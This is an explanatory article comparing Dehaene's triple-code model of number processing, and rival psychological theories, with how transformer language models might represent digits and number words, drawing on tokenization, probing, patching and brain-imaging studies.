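# The triple-code model of number processing and its possible analogues in transformers

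## The question, and how a transformer holds a number

In 1992 the French cognitive neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposed the triple-code model, a psychological theory about the forms in which people hold numbers in mind. If a person sees "7 + 5" on one card and "seven plus five" on another, and answers "twelve" both times, we can't tell from her answers which forms she used. She may have converted both sums to a single inner form before adding, or turned the words into digits first, or worked in digits for one card and in words for the other. Likewise, if a language model, a program that continues text, returns 12 for both versions, we can't tell from that alone whether it ever represented "7" and "seven" in the same way.

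Dehaene proposes that people represent numbers in three linked inner forms, or codes. The verbal code represents a number as a string of words, and the visual code represents it as a string of Arabic digits. The magnitude code represents roughly how large the number is, so that 7 lies close to 8 and far from 70. These codes are internal, whereas a number's format is the way somebody writes or shows it (7, seven, a photograph of a digit, seven dots). The code need not match the format, since a person who sees the digit 7 can silently name it and carry on in words.

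Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, develop any internal representations of number through training. Nobody designed them to use three codes, so only experiments can show which representations they have. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) use the triple-code model as part of their background and examine how four language models represent the numbers 1 to 9, both as digits and as English words. A model might keep the two formats separate throughout or merge them partway through. It might also store them in different places but arrange them similarly, with 7 between 6 and 8 in each, in which case calling this one code or two is partly a matter of taste.

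### Inside a transformer

Before a transformer processes text, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. *TokSuite*, a comparison of fourteen tokenizers by Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), explains that each token in the vocabulary has an ID, which the model uses to look up a vector (a list of numbers) in a table. "7" and "seven" have separate entries in the table, so any similarity between them has to come from training, which may have made the two stored vectors similar or led later stages of the model to produce similar vectors for them.

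From there the vector passes through a stack of layers. None of them replaces it. Each layer computes something and adds the result, so that at any depth the vector for a token is the sum of its starting value and everything the earlier layers contributed. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In simplified form, with $h$ for the stream at one token:

$$h_{\text{after}} = h_{\text{before}} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

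*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes the different jobs of the two added terms. Attention moves information between tokens, using several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head copies some information from certain tokens to others. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately and does most of the transforming. It is made up of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream, and the larger that number, the more the neuron adds of its own fixed vector. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) put 28 neurons at about 0.2% of one MLP in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, so that layer has about 14,000 neurons.

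In "seven plus five =", the stream at the equals sign starts with no information about seven or five. Attention heads have to bring both numbers from the earlier tokens before an MLP can combine them. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final token into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and the next token is chosen using those probabilities. If the vocabulary has no single token for 12, the model needs one pass for the 1 and another for the 2.

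A feature is a direction in the stream, or a small set of directions, that stands for one property, such as "is even" or "ends in 7". An engineer can point to heads and neurons but not to features, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) rightly treats features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses. Some features need two directions. For example, the last digit of a number can be represented as an angle on a circle, so that 7, 17 and 27 all land on the same point. Researchers call this a Fourier feature with period 10. A subspace is a small set of directions within the stream, which might hold one feature or several. A circuit, as defined in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), is the path through heads and MLPs that computes some behaviour, such as adding two numbers.

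In these terms, the question about "7" and "seven" is testable. Do both produce the same features in the residual stream, and if so, at which layer? Do the same heads and neurons then process those features?

### How tokenizers cut digits and words

Before any of that, the tokenizer treats the formats differently, in ways that vary by model. Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 are two open model families that appear often in this research.

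| Written form | Llama 3 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 47 | 4, 7 |
| 4700 | 470, 0 | 4, 7, 0, 0 |
| forty-seven | two or more pieces, with a cut at the hyphen | two or more pieces, with a cut at the hyphen |

Qwen's tokenizer splits every number into single digits. Newer Llama versions have a token for every number of one, two or three digits, as *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes. *IGC* (2025), a project to build a calculator into Llama 3.1 8B, found that the tokenizer splits longer numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. Both families' tokenizers first split text wherever letters meet punctuation, so "forty-seven" can never be one token, although a common word such as "seven" usually is.

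Llama 3 splits digits into groups of three from the left, so the token 470 begins 4700, 47000 and 470000. In models of this type, a token can draw only on what came before it, so the number's size is still undetermined at 470. In "four thousand seven hundred", the second word roughly settles the size. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the right, which splits 4700 into 4 and 700, the same break as in the spoken number. The hundreds, tens and units of a long number then always share the last token. The first token still doesn't determine the size, since 4 begins 4700000 as well as 4700. A comma can also change the split. Llama's rule divides 4359 into 435 and 9, but *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) shows that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 split "4,359" into 4, a comma and 359.

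All this makes it hard to compare formats fairly. A researcher comparing "47" with "forty-seven" must first pick a vector for each. When a number has several tokens, researchers usually pick the last token's vector, because only at that position can the model combine information from the whole number. But in Qwen the last token of 47 is 7, and its stream begins with the same vector as the stream for the number seven, so 47 and 7 may look alike for a reason unrelated to magnitude. This overlap doesn't exist in Llama 3. Hu and colleagues used only the numbers 1 to 9, which mostly avoids the problem but leaves out every number with internal structure.

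Accuracy also depends on how many tokens a number is split into. Reddy and colleagues tested language models on the same sums in many numeral scripts and fitted a statistical model to the right and wrong answers. With the script held constant, each extra token per digit multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.82 (a coefficient of −0.198 on the log scale). A gap in accuracy between two formats can therefore come partly from how the numbers are split into tokens.

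Tokenization also affects what a model learns to compute. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on three-digit addition. They varied the tokens of the question and the answer separately, using either one token per digit or one per number. All numbers were written backwards, units first, so that no answer digit depended on a later one. Models that had to produce the whole answer as one token held all three of its digits in the residual stream at the equals sign. Models that produced it digit by digit held only the next digit. How the question was tokenized made little difference. With the digits in normal order, where a carry from the units can change the tens, some later digits did appear early. The models had only four layers, and nobody has run the same controlled test at full scale. Still,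 the result suggests that Llama 3 and Qwen, whose tokenizers differ in this way, may hold numbers differently simply because they were trained to predict different tokens.

Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on mathematical or numerical reasoning in language models. Only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers into tokens, while 83 compared models that split them in two different ways without mentioning the difference.

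Results can still agree across tokenizers, though. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports consistent patterns in Qwen3, which mostly splits digits, and in Olmo3, which mainly groups them by three. A finding about formats deserves more trust when it holds for both kinds of tokenizer. The difference can also be useful. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) examines whether models process numbers digit by digit, and deliberately concentrates on models with multi-digit tokens because any digit-wise processing in them must come from the model, not the tokenizer.

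### Similarity, probes and patching

The simplest way to compare "7" and "seven" is to take the vector for each and measure the angle between them. The standard measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 0.96, and (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Hu and colleagues put numbers into short sentences such as "I have a total of 3 apples", took the vector at the number, and computed similarities from those vectors. A similarity of 0.8 between "seven" and "7" means little unless "seven" is less similar to "8".

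A low cosine similarity between digits and their number words isn't conclusive either, because the two sets can still share a geometry. Suppose the digits 1 to 9 lie along a curve in one region of the space, and the words "one" to "nine" lie along the same curve in another region, turned by a right angle. Each word would have a low similarity to its digit, but the distances within the two sets would match perfectly. Procrustes analysis, which Hu and colleagues also use, can detect this. It shifts, rotates and rescales one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining misfit. As a check, they shuffle the numbers, so that 3 has to match 8, for example, and measure how much worse the fit becomes.

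A linear probe asks for something more specific. The researcher picks a quantity, such as the size of a number, and looks for a formula that recovers it from the model's vectors:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the vector at some layer, and the researcher fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on one set of examples and tests them on another. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) uses the base-2 logarithm of a number as the target. The probe should return about 9.15 for 570, whether it is written as 570 or as 5.7 × 10². If one set of weights works for both notations, then size lies along a common direction in both. Fitting the probe on one format and testing it on the other is a stricter test, because fitting it on both can produce a compromise between two separate directions.

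If a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that a linear formula can't extract. A more flexible probe might find it, but might also compute the answer itself. Baeumel and colleagues suspect this happened when their probe with an extra layer found digits that the linear one did not. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Yuchi and colleagues make this point about their models, which often failed to name the larger of two numbers when a probe on the same models could. Similarity between vectors has the same limit, because two vectors can be close along directions that no later part of the network uses.

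To find out what a model uses, one has to change something inside it and watch the output. In patching, researchers save part of the model's internal state while it runs on one input, then substitute it for the corresponding state during a run on a second input. Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B which month comes six months after August. They saved the state at the last token partway through the network and put it into the run for an ordinary addition, such as "3 + 4 =". Without the patch, the model should print 7. August is the eighth month, so if the model had solved the calendar question by adding 6 and 8, the patched run should print 14. In over 60% of such cases, the patched run printed the expected sum, counting outputs that were exactly 100 too high, and it never printed a month.

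They did not replace the whole vector. They swapped only the part that lies in a chosen subspace:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_o + R\,(R^{\top} h_c - R^{\top} h_o)$$

The vector $h_o$ comes from the addition, $h_c$ comes from the calendar question, and the columns of $R$ are the directions of the subspace. The swap leaves everything outside those directions unchanged. A computer search chooses $R$ so that swaps change the output in the desired way, so success on examples like those used in the search is weaker evidence than it seems. Feucht and colleagues ran the search separately for each task and then patched between tasks, which is a much fairer test.

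The same method works for the two cards. A researcher can replace the state at the 4 in "4 + 2" with the state at "seven" in "seven plus two". If the model then prints 9, the rest of the network has handled a number given as a word just as it would handle a digit. If it still prints 6, or something senseless, either the two formats did not yet share a representation at that layer or the researcher swapped the wrong part of the state. The researcher can't tell which from one failed patch.

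## What the triple-code model claims, and what its rivals predict

Psychologists developed the main theories of number processing between 1985 and 2004 to explain how people read, compare and calculate with numbers. The theories differ on where, if anywhere, formats such as number words and digits share a representation. They therefore also differ on whether patching a transformer's activations for "seven" into "4 + 2" should work.

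In 1995 Dehaene and the neurologist Laurent Cohen tied each code of the triple-code model to particular brain areas. Dehaene (2002) restates the combined theory in *Verbal and Nonverbal Representations of Numbers in the Human Brain*. In this theory, each code serves its own tasks, and two-way links connect all three.

### What each code holds

The visual code represents 47 as a 4 followed by a 7, whatever the typeface. People use it for multi-digit written calculation and for deciding whether a number is odd or even. They can tell that 12 is even from its last digit, without knowing how large 12 is.

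The verbal code represents 47 as the word "forty" followed by "seven". People use this code to count and to recall the multiplication table. They learn the table by reciting it, so "nine times nine" calls up "eighty-one" much as the first half of a proverb calls up the second.

The magnitude code represents 47 as a point on a line and is used for comparison, estimation and rough calculation. Faye, Jacquin-Courtois and colleagues (2019), in *Numerical cognition*, stress that this code is not symbolic. A person can access it from a cloud of dots, a digit or a word. In the theory, it gives digits and number words their meaning.

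This division of labour follows from what each code contains. The magnitude code places 47 near 46 and 48, but too roughly to distinguish odd from even. The only information in the verbal code that "nine" is larger than "five" is that "nine" comes later in the counting list.

Dehaene, Manuela Piazza, Philippe Pinel and Cohen extended the theory in 2003. According to *The role of the intraparietal sulcus in numeracy* (Duricy, Durisko and Fiez, 2025), the extension divided number processing in the parietal lobe among three regions, one for quantity, one for verbal facts and one for moving attention along the number line. These regions don't match the three codes, because the visual code lies outside the parietal lobe and shifting attention is a process without its own code. Duricy and colleagues still call the triple-code model the most prevalent theory of how the brain handles numbers.

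### Three tasks traced through the model

Someone reading 47 aloud recognises the two digits and converts them straight into words. This takes rules, because a 4 becomes "forty" in the tens place and "four" in the units place. For longer numerals, *An Input Lexicon for Familiar Numbers* (Lochy and Schiltz, 2022) describes a reader who splits the digits into groups of three from the right, retrieves words from the correct class (units, teens or tens) and puts them in order with "hundred" and "thousand". Dehaene calls this direct route from digits to words asemantic because it doesn't use magnitude. The model also has a semantic route, from digits to magnitude to words, but the magnitude code is approximate, so this route is better suited to producing "about fifty" than "forty-seven".

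Some familiar numerals may bypass the rules. Lochy and Schiltz flashed four-digit numbers at people trained in history, then asked which of two digits had appeared in a given position. For the second position, participants chose correctly 90% of the time when the number was a famous date and 85% when it was not. This resembles the advantage readers show for letters inside real words, which suggests that people store some numerals whole. The evidence is modest, because the analysis covered 24 participants and 15 dates.

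In the triple-code model, a person choosing the larger of 5 and 8 converts each digit from the visual code to the magnitude code, then picks the number further along the mental number line. If she reads "five" and "eight" instead, the numbers reach the magnitude code from the verbal code, and the rest of the process is the same. Words may take longer to read than digits, but the model predicts that the difference between the two numbers will affect her choice equally in both formats.

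In the triple-code model, a person answers 6 × 7 by converting the digits into the words "six times seven" and recalling "forty-two" from the memorised multiplication table. She then says the answer, or converts it back to digits and writes 42. She doesn't use the numbers' magnitudes. When she has no memorised answer, which Dehaene considers typical of subtraction, she takes a longer route. For 11 − 4, she would convert both numbers into magnitudes, work on those, and then name the result. A small addition such as 4 + 2 can be solved by either route.

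In the triple-code model, multiplication and subtraction depend on different codes. Researchers can therefore test more than whether a system represents digits and number words similarly. If the model is right, damage to the magnitude code should impair subtraction and comparison but spare most of the multiplication table.

### The distance, size and ratio effects

The case for a magnitude code began with reaction times. In 1967 Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer timed people as they picked the larger of two digits, and found that people were faster with 5 and 9 than with 8 and 9. This is called the distance effect, where comparison gets easier as the gap between the numbers grows. In the size effect, comparison gets harder as the numbers grow and the gap stays the same. For example, Faye and colleagues note that 4 and 5 are easier to compare than 18 and 19. Both effects follow if difficulty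 depends on the ratio of the two numbers, which is called the ratio effect. Comparing 16 and 20 should then be about as hard as comparing 4 and 5, although the gap is four times as wide.

Two-digit numbers show the distance effect too. Dehaene describes an experiment he ran with Emmanuel Dupoux and Jacques Mehler, in which people judged whether a number was larger or smaller than 65. They were slower to answer "smaller" for 59 than for 51. The 5 in the tens place is enough to give the answer in both cases, so anyone who compared digit by digit could have ignored the units. Dehaene concludes that people convert the whole numeral into one quantity before they compare.

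A compressed number line would produce all three effects. On such a line the numbers crowd together as they get larger, as they do on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1 to 2 is 0.69 and the step from 8 to 9 is only 0.12. Dehaene (2007) gathers the equations for this and related ideas into what he calls a sort of "standard model" of numerical cognition. In a simple version, seeing the number $n$ produces an internal value $x_n$ that varies from one occasion to the next around $\ln n$, with the same spread $w$ for every number:

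$$x_n \sim \mathcal{N}(\ln n,\; w^2)$$

To compare $a$ with $b$, the person picks whichever internal value is larger. Her chance of being right is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|\ln (a/b)|}{\sqrt{2}\,w}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. Only the ratio $a/b$ appears in the formula, so the ratio effect is built in and the other two follow from it. With $w$ set at 0.15 for illustration, she would be right 99.7% of the time for 5 and 9 but 71% for 8 and 9. For 4 and 5 the figure is 85%, for 18 and 19 it is 60%, and for 16 and 20 it is 85% again.

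Those error rates are realistic for clouds of dots shown too briefly to count. With digits, educated adults almost never say that 8 is larger than 9, but the difficulty slows them down. Accuracy would also depend only on the ratio if the numbers were evenly spaced and the spread grew in proportion to the number. Comparison times and errors therefore can't easily show whether the number line is logarithmic. In a transformer, researchers can examine the spacing directly, which is one reason to fit probes to both $n$ and $\log n$.

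### McCloskey's single code

McCloskey (1992), in *Cognitive mechanisms in numerical processing*, defends a model he proposed with Alfonso Caramazza and Annamaria Basili in 1985. In this model, comprehension mechanisms convert every numeral, whether in digits or words, into an abstract representation. Calculation uses only these abstract representations, and separate production mechanisms convert them back into digits or words.

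McCloskey specifies what the abstract code contains. It lists the basic quantities in a number and the power of ten that goes with each, so 5030 becomes

$$\{5\}\,10\text{EXP}3,\quad \{3\}\,10\text{EXP}1$$

or five thousands and three tens. The digits in braces are only his notation; he means quantities, and chose the odd notation so that nobody would mistake them for numerals. To understand "six hundred forty", a person looks up each word separately and then uses the word order to work out that the six belongs to the hundreds. The result is {6}10EXP2, {4}10EXP1, the same as for 640.

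All three tasks go through this code. To read 47 aloud, a person turns it into {4}10EXP1, {7}10EXP0 and then into "forty-seven". To solve 6 × 7, the person turns the digits into {6} and {7}, retrieves {4}10EXP1, {2}10EXP0 from memory, and only then chooses between writing 42 and saying it. The model has no direct path from digits to words, and it does not store the times table as words.

Dehaene and McCloskey both propose a central representation that all formats can reach, but McCloskey's is exact. It isn't a magnitude code in the sense defined earlier, because neighbouring numbers need not have similar codes. For example, 49 and 50 have no component in common. Someone comparing 59 with 65 in this code could stop at the tens, so the extra slowness for 59 needs another explanation. McCloskey cites the experiment by Dehaene, Dupoux and Mehler as a contrasting view of how people represent numbers.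 For a transformer, the corresponding question is whether the part of the representation that digits and words share contains the exact number or only its approximate size.

### Campbell and Clark's interacting codes

In 1988 Jamie Campbell and James Clark proposed the encoding-complex model, which has no central code. In this model, people have many format-specific representations, such as the look of a written digit and the sound of a spoken word, and any of these can activate the others. Each can help with understanding, calculating and answering. "Seven" and 7 are strongly associated, but a person can use either without first converting it into a central code.

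Campbell and Clark reanalysed the reading errors of a brain-damaged patient whom McCloskey's group had studied, as *Arithmetic Memory Is Modality Specific* (Myers and Szücs, 2015) recounts. They found that wrong answers tended to resemble the right ones in several ways at once, including how the digits looked and whether the numbers were odd or even. In McCloskey's model, a digit's appearance should stop mattering once the digit has been converted into the abstract code. If appearance still affects which word the patient says, some visual information has been kept after that conversion.

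The weakness of a theory with this many interacting parts is that it can fit a great many results. It predicts that format will sometimes affect calculation, but is less definite about when and by how much. McCloskey's theory is easier to refute because it rules out such effects altogether. However, any experiment that finds no difference between formats counts as support for his theory, and a small or insensitive experiment can miss a real difference. Myers and Szücs report that Roi Cohen Kadosh and Vincent Walsh made this criticism in 2009 of most of the evidence for abstract number codes.

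### ADAPT and transcoding by rule

Pierre Barrouillet, Valérie Camos, Pierre Perruchet and Xavier Seron published ADAPT ("A Developmental, Asemantic, and Procedural model for Transcoding") in 2004. The model covers only how people write spoken numbers in digits, not how they compare or multiply numbers.

In ADAPT, a person writes numerals by following rules and never consults the magnitude. On hearing "three hundred five", she retrieves a 3. At "hundred", she opens two empty places after it. She puts the 5 in the last place, fills the gap with a zero and writes 305. A child who hasn't yet mastered the rule for "hundred" may write 3005, which is far from the right quantity but is what a faulty procedure could produce. With practice, people retrieve common forms such as 47 whole, so they need fewer steps.

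ADAPT is compatible with the triple-code model, whose asemantic route needs some mechanism like it. Lochy and Schiltz class both as theories in which people can transcode numbers without accessing magnitude, and McCloskey's as one in which they must go through meaning. But ADAPT omits the semantic route that Dehaene allows alongside the direct one.

### Observations that separate the theories

| Theories | Observation that would separate them |
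|---|---|
| Triple-code, McCloskey | A person reads 47 aloud correctly but has lost all sense of how large it is. Dehaene's direct route allows this. In McCloskey's model, reading aloud depends on meaning. |
| Triple-code, Campbell and Clark | The distance effect is stronger for words than for digits, even after correcting for reading time. Campbell and Clark allow this. A magnitude code common to all formats does not. |
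| McCloskey, Campbell and Clark | Number words slow down hard sums more than easy ones. McCloskey expects a constant cost for reading the words, whatever the sum. |
| Triple-code, ADAPT | People write "eight" as 8 faster after seeing seven dots than after seeing two. Dehaene's semantic route could produce this. ADAPT has no means of producing it. |
| McCloskey, ADAPT | A person who no longer understands quantities still writes numbers correctly from dictation. ADAPT allows this and McCloskey does not. |
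| Campbell and Clark, ADAPT | Slips in dictation drift towards digits that look alike or are both odd. ADAPT ties errors to the number of steps and the load on memory. |

None of these is quite decisive alone. If a person can read 47 but can't judge its size, McCloskey could say that she still has the abstract code and has lost only the procedure for comparing numbers. He would then need to show that she can use the code for something else, such as sums.

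Myers and Szücs tested whether a number's format still matters during calculation. Participants saw a number from 1 to 9, written as a digit or a word. After it disappeared, they saw a second number with a proposed total and judged whether the total was correct. If an abstract code had replaced the first number by then, its original format should have made no difference. But when the second number was a digit, reaction time depended on the format of the first.

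The result counts against McCloskey's theory. How far it counts against Dehaene's depends on how his theory is interpreted. Myers and Szücs read it as sending every calculation that requires meaning through the magnitude code, which would make it similar to McCloskey's. But Dehaene's account lets people answer well-learned additions from verbal memory without using magnitude, so it is compatible with some effects of format in simple sums. Campbell and Epp later proposed a hybrid of the triple-code and encoding-complex models, which predicts such effects.

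Dehaene's model would face a harder problem if language influenced the magnitude code itself. Dowker and Nuerk, in *Linguistic Influences on Mathematical Cognition*, write that recent work has substantially challenged the idea of a core magnitude representation largely independent of language. If they are right, the magnitude code is not the shared, language-neutral representation that the theory requires.

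### Four things one might find in a transformer

Psychologists have had to infer number codes from people's response times and errors. Researchers can inspect a transformer's vectors directly, so they can restate the theories as claims about directions in the residual stream. There are four main possibilities for how a transformer represents "7" and "seven".

1. **The same directions.** Both formats produce the same number features, and whatever reads those features later can't tell which format they came from. McCloskey would expect this for the exact number. Dehaene would expect it for approximate size, with features for digits and for words remaining separate alongside it.

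2. **Shared geometry along different directions.** The digits have the same arrangement as the words but lie elsewhere in the space. No theory of human number processing predicts this in particular, since none of them concerns directions. It would be an unsurprising thing for a network to learn, because "7" and "seven" turn up in similar sentences, and each set could pick up the same arrangement without any mechanism in common.

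3. **Separate codes.** The two formats differ in arrangement as well as position. Digits might cluster by their last digit, for instance, and words by how they are built, with "seventeen" near "seventy". This is closest to Campbell and Clark, and it also describes Dehaene's visual and verbal codes taken without the magnitude code.

4. **A resemblance due to the answer.** "7 + 5 =" and "seven plus five =" may both lead the model to print 12. Near the last layer the two vectors will then be alike because they prepare the same token, even if the model handled the inputs in unrelated ways.

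The fourth can look like the first, so an experiment has to rule it out. A researcher can ask for one answer in digits and the other in words, so that the outputs share only the number. Or she can take the vector at the number itself, before the model has a sum to answer. Even there, the vector can reflect the model's prediction of the next word. In "I have 7 apples", the vector at 7 helps to predict the plural "apples", as the vectors at 3 and 8 would, but 1 would be followed by the singular "apple". If the vectors for 1 and "one" both differ from those for the other numbers, English grammar may be the reason.

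More than one of the four possibilities can hold in the same model. Early layers could keep the formats apart and later ones merge them, or the formats could share a direction for size but not for the last digit. The triple-code model requires a mixture in which each code supports particular tasks. Suppose a researcher disables a magnitude direction common to digits and words. A model organised as Dehaene describes should get worse at choosing the larger number but still answer 6 × 7 correctly and convert "forty-seven" to 47. If the model instead uses a single McCloskey-style code for all three tasks, disabling that code should harm all of them.

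### A toy example

Two dimensions are enough to show why the first two possibilities are easy to confuse. Let the digit $n$ lie at $(n, 0)$ and the word for $n$ at $(0, n)$, so that 7 is at $(7, 0)$ and "seven" is at $(0, 7)$. A linear probe reads a vector $(x, y)$ as

$$\hat{n} = w_1 x + w_2 y + b$$

Suppose the researcher fits the probe on digits. The best fit has $w_1 = 1$ and $b = 0$. Because $y$ is zero for every digit, the data don't determine $w_2$, and the usual fitting methods set it to zero. The probe then gives the correct value for every digit and 0 for every word. She might conclude that digits and words have nothing in common.

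Now suppose she fits the probe on both formats together. The solution is $\hat{n} = x + y$, which reads every digit and word correctly. Even if she fits it only on 1 to 6 in both formats, it reads 7, 8 and 9 without error. She might conclude from this that the model has a single code for number.

The vectors are the same in both cases. What they have is shared geometry, since a quarter turn maps each digit onto its word:

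$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} n \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ n \end{pmatrix}$$

So a high score for a jointly fitted probe does not show a shared code, and a digit probe's failure on words does not show that the codes are unrelated. If the words lay in scrambled order along the second axis, with "seven" at $(0, 2)$ and "two" at $(0, 9)$, the digit probe would still return 0 for all of them, but the rotation would no longer match digits to words and the joint probe would fail. To tell shared geometry from separate codes, the researcher needs to compare how digits and words are arranged as well as transfer the probe.

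The joint probe's sum, $x + y$, gives the right number in either format, and a neuron in the next layer could compute it in one step. If the model has such a neuron, the formats merge there. The probe doesn't show whether it does, so the researcher still has to test this by patching. If she replaces the digit 4, $(4, 0)$, with "seven", $(0, 7)$, a later layer that uses $x + y$ will receive 7, and one that uses only $x$ will receive 0.

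A third coordinate can represent the fourth possibility. Let $z$ stand for the answer the model is about to print. At the equals sign, "7 + 5 =" and "seven plus five =" both have $z = 12$. If $z$ is large compared with $x$ and $y$, the two vectors will look nearly identical, even if the words are in scrambled order along the second axis.

### Where the analogy is weak

A text model receives both digits and number words as tokens, so "7" isn't visual and "seven" isn't verbal in Dehaene's sense. At most, a model could have a digit code and a word code. Its tokens also may not match the units people use. For example, Llama 3 groups digits from the left, while people group them from the right.

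The magnitude code also has a different origin. Faye and colleagues describe the theory that humans and many animals are born with a sense of quantity, to which people later attach symbols. A model trained only on text has no such sense and must learn that 8 is more than 7 from how people write. It could also learn a feature that tracks how common a number is rather than how large it is. Because small numbers appear in text more often than large ones, that feature would put the numbers in nearly the right order.

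Dehaene argues that people store the times table in words because they learn it by reciting it. A transformer never recites, and its training text contains "6 × 7 = 42" in digits many times, so its multiplication facts may well depend on digits. That would contradict the triple-code model's assignment of multiplication to the verbal code, but it would fit the underlying idea that rote facts are stored in the format in which they were learned.

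Routes are also harder to identify in a transformer than in the brain, where an asemantic route can be a physical pathway that avoids the areas for quantity. Every token in a transformer passes through every layer, so "route" can only mean the set of features and components that the output depends on.

A transformer has no reaction times in the human sense, because it runs the same layers for each token whether the comparison is easy or hard. A distance effect would therefore have to appear as more errors or less confident answers when the numbers are close, or as greater similarity between the vectors of neighbouring numbers.

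## How well the three codes hold up in studies of people

Dehaene and Cohen placed the visual code on the underside of the brain towards the back, and the magnitude code in the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe, both in both hemispheres. They placed the verbal code in the language areas of the left hemisphere. Researchers can therefore look for the codes by scanning healthy people, recording with electrodes inside the skull, or testing patients with damage in a known place.

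Most studies of people support a split between approximate quantity and exact, language-based number. The evidence is much less clear on whether digits, words and dots all lead to the same magnitude code, which is the claim that matters most for a comparison with transformers.

### Scans and magnetic pulses

In *Examining the Triple Code Model in numerical cognition*, Skagenholt, Träff and colleagues (2018) tested all three codes in one experiment using functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. They report being the first to do this with adults. Their 46 participants picked the larger of two digits, two number words or two clouds of dots. In a control task, they picked the capital letter from a pair such as "A" and "f". Subtracting the activity in the control task from the activity in the number tasks should leave the activity due to number.

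Activity for the verbal code appeared roughly where the model predicts. Number words activated two of the four left-hemisphere language areas that the researchers had named in advance. A spot in the right inferior temporal gyrus, on the underside of the brain, responded more to digits than to words or dots, but the researchers found it only after widening their search area from 5 to 15 millimetres, and it covered just two voxels, the 3-millimetre cubes that make up the scan. The evidence was weakest for the magnitude code. Dots should engage this code directly, yet they produced no activity above threshold in the intraparietal sulcus. Digits and words activated only a voxel or two there, all on the right side.

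The model did better when Skagenholt and colleagues compared hard pairs with easy ones. In all three formats, the same part of the left intraparietal sulcus was more active for close pairs, such as 5 and 6, than for distant pairs, such as 3 and 7. A common magnitude code would explain this, but so would a general process that is more active during any close decision. The reaction times don't distinguish between these explanations. With digits, participants took 460 milliseconds for close pairs and 483 for distant ones, the reverse of the usual distance effect, and words showed the same reversal. Each pair stayed on the screen for two seconds before the response screen appeared, so many participants had probably decided before timing began.

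Faye and colleagues pooled 28 imaging studies and found activity in the intraparietal sulcus on both sides of the brain, for symbols as well as for dots. They found no part of the parietal lobe that responded more to one than to the other. Another meta-analysis had found such parts. Faye and colleagues attributed the disagreement to its choice of tasks and its looser threshold, which accepted clusters of 50 cubic millimetres where they required 100. However, they counted both digits and number words as symbols, so their pooled result can't be used to tell whether the brain responds differently to those two formats.

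The left angular gyrus is a problem for the model. In the 2003 version of the model, this area, next to the intraparietal sulcus, retrieves memorised facts such as the multiplication table. Faye and colleagues found it active in almost every condition, including the comparison of symbols, which should not need memorised facts. They suggest that the area also matches digits to quantities.

Magnetic stimulation briefly disturbs a brain area, which can show whether a person needs that area for a task. *Probing Our Built-in Calculator*, a review of non-invasive stimulation studies of arithmetic, supports the model's claim that subtraction and similar operations depend on the intraparietal sulcus, but not its claim that multiplication depends on the left angular gyrus. Scans show activity in the left angular gyrus during arithmetic, but the stimulation studies give no good evidence that arithmetic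 relies on it. Similarly, a probe can detect information in a transformer's activations even when patching gives no good evidence that the transformer uses it.

### Looking for a store of digits

If people have a visual code for digits, some part of the brain should treat digits differently from other shapes. Peters, De Smedt and Op de Beeck (2015), in *The neural representation of Arabic digits in visual cortex*, scanned 12 adults while they subtracted numbers shown as digits, Dutch number words or dots. A region of the occipital lobe on each side of the brain was more active for digits than for words, which made these two regions candidates for the site of the visual code.

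But number words contain more characters than digits. In a second experiment, the same people saw strings of two or five characters, all digits or all letters, and judged whether the first and last characters were in the right order. This time the candidate regions responded more to letters. Peters and colleagues concluded that they had not found a digit area, and that the first result came from the task or the length of the words.

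They did find a difference between digits and letters in the pattern of activity across many voxels. In the visual word form area, a patch of cortex that responds strongly to written words, the patterns for digit strings resembled one another, as did the patterns for letter strings, whatever the length of the strings. Digits can evidently have a distinct code without a dedicated region. The same would be true of a transformer that represented digits along particular directions but had no neurons reserved for them.

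fMRI may also miss a small digit area. Peters and colleagues point out that Shum and colleagues, recording from electrodes inside the skull, located one in the inferior temporal gyrus, at a place where fMRI loses much of its signal.

### Recordings inside the skull

*Investigating the Triple Code Model in numerical cognition using stereotactic electroencephalography* (Rockhill, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from about 2,500 electrode contacts in 13 people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted the electrodes to find where their seizures began. The patients saw or heard the numbers one to nine as digits, dots, spoken words or series of beeps. For each contact, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the presentation of a number from the pause between trials.

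| Format | Contacts where the classifier beat chance |
|---|---|
| Spoken words | 962 |
| Beeps | 781 |
| Digits | 360 |
| Dots | 342 |
| All four formats | 74 |

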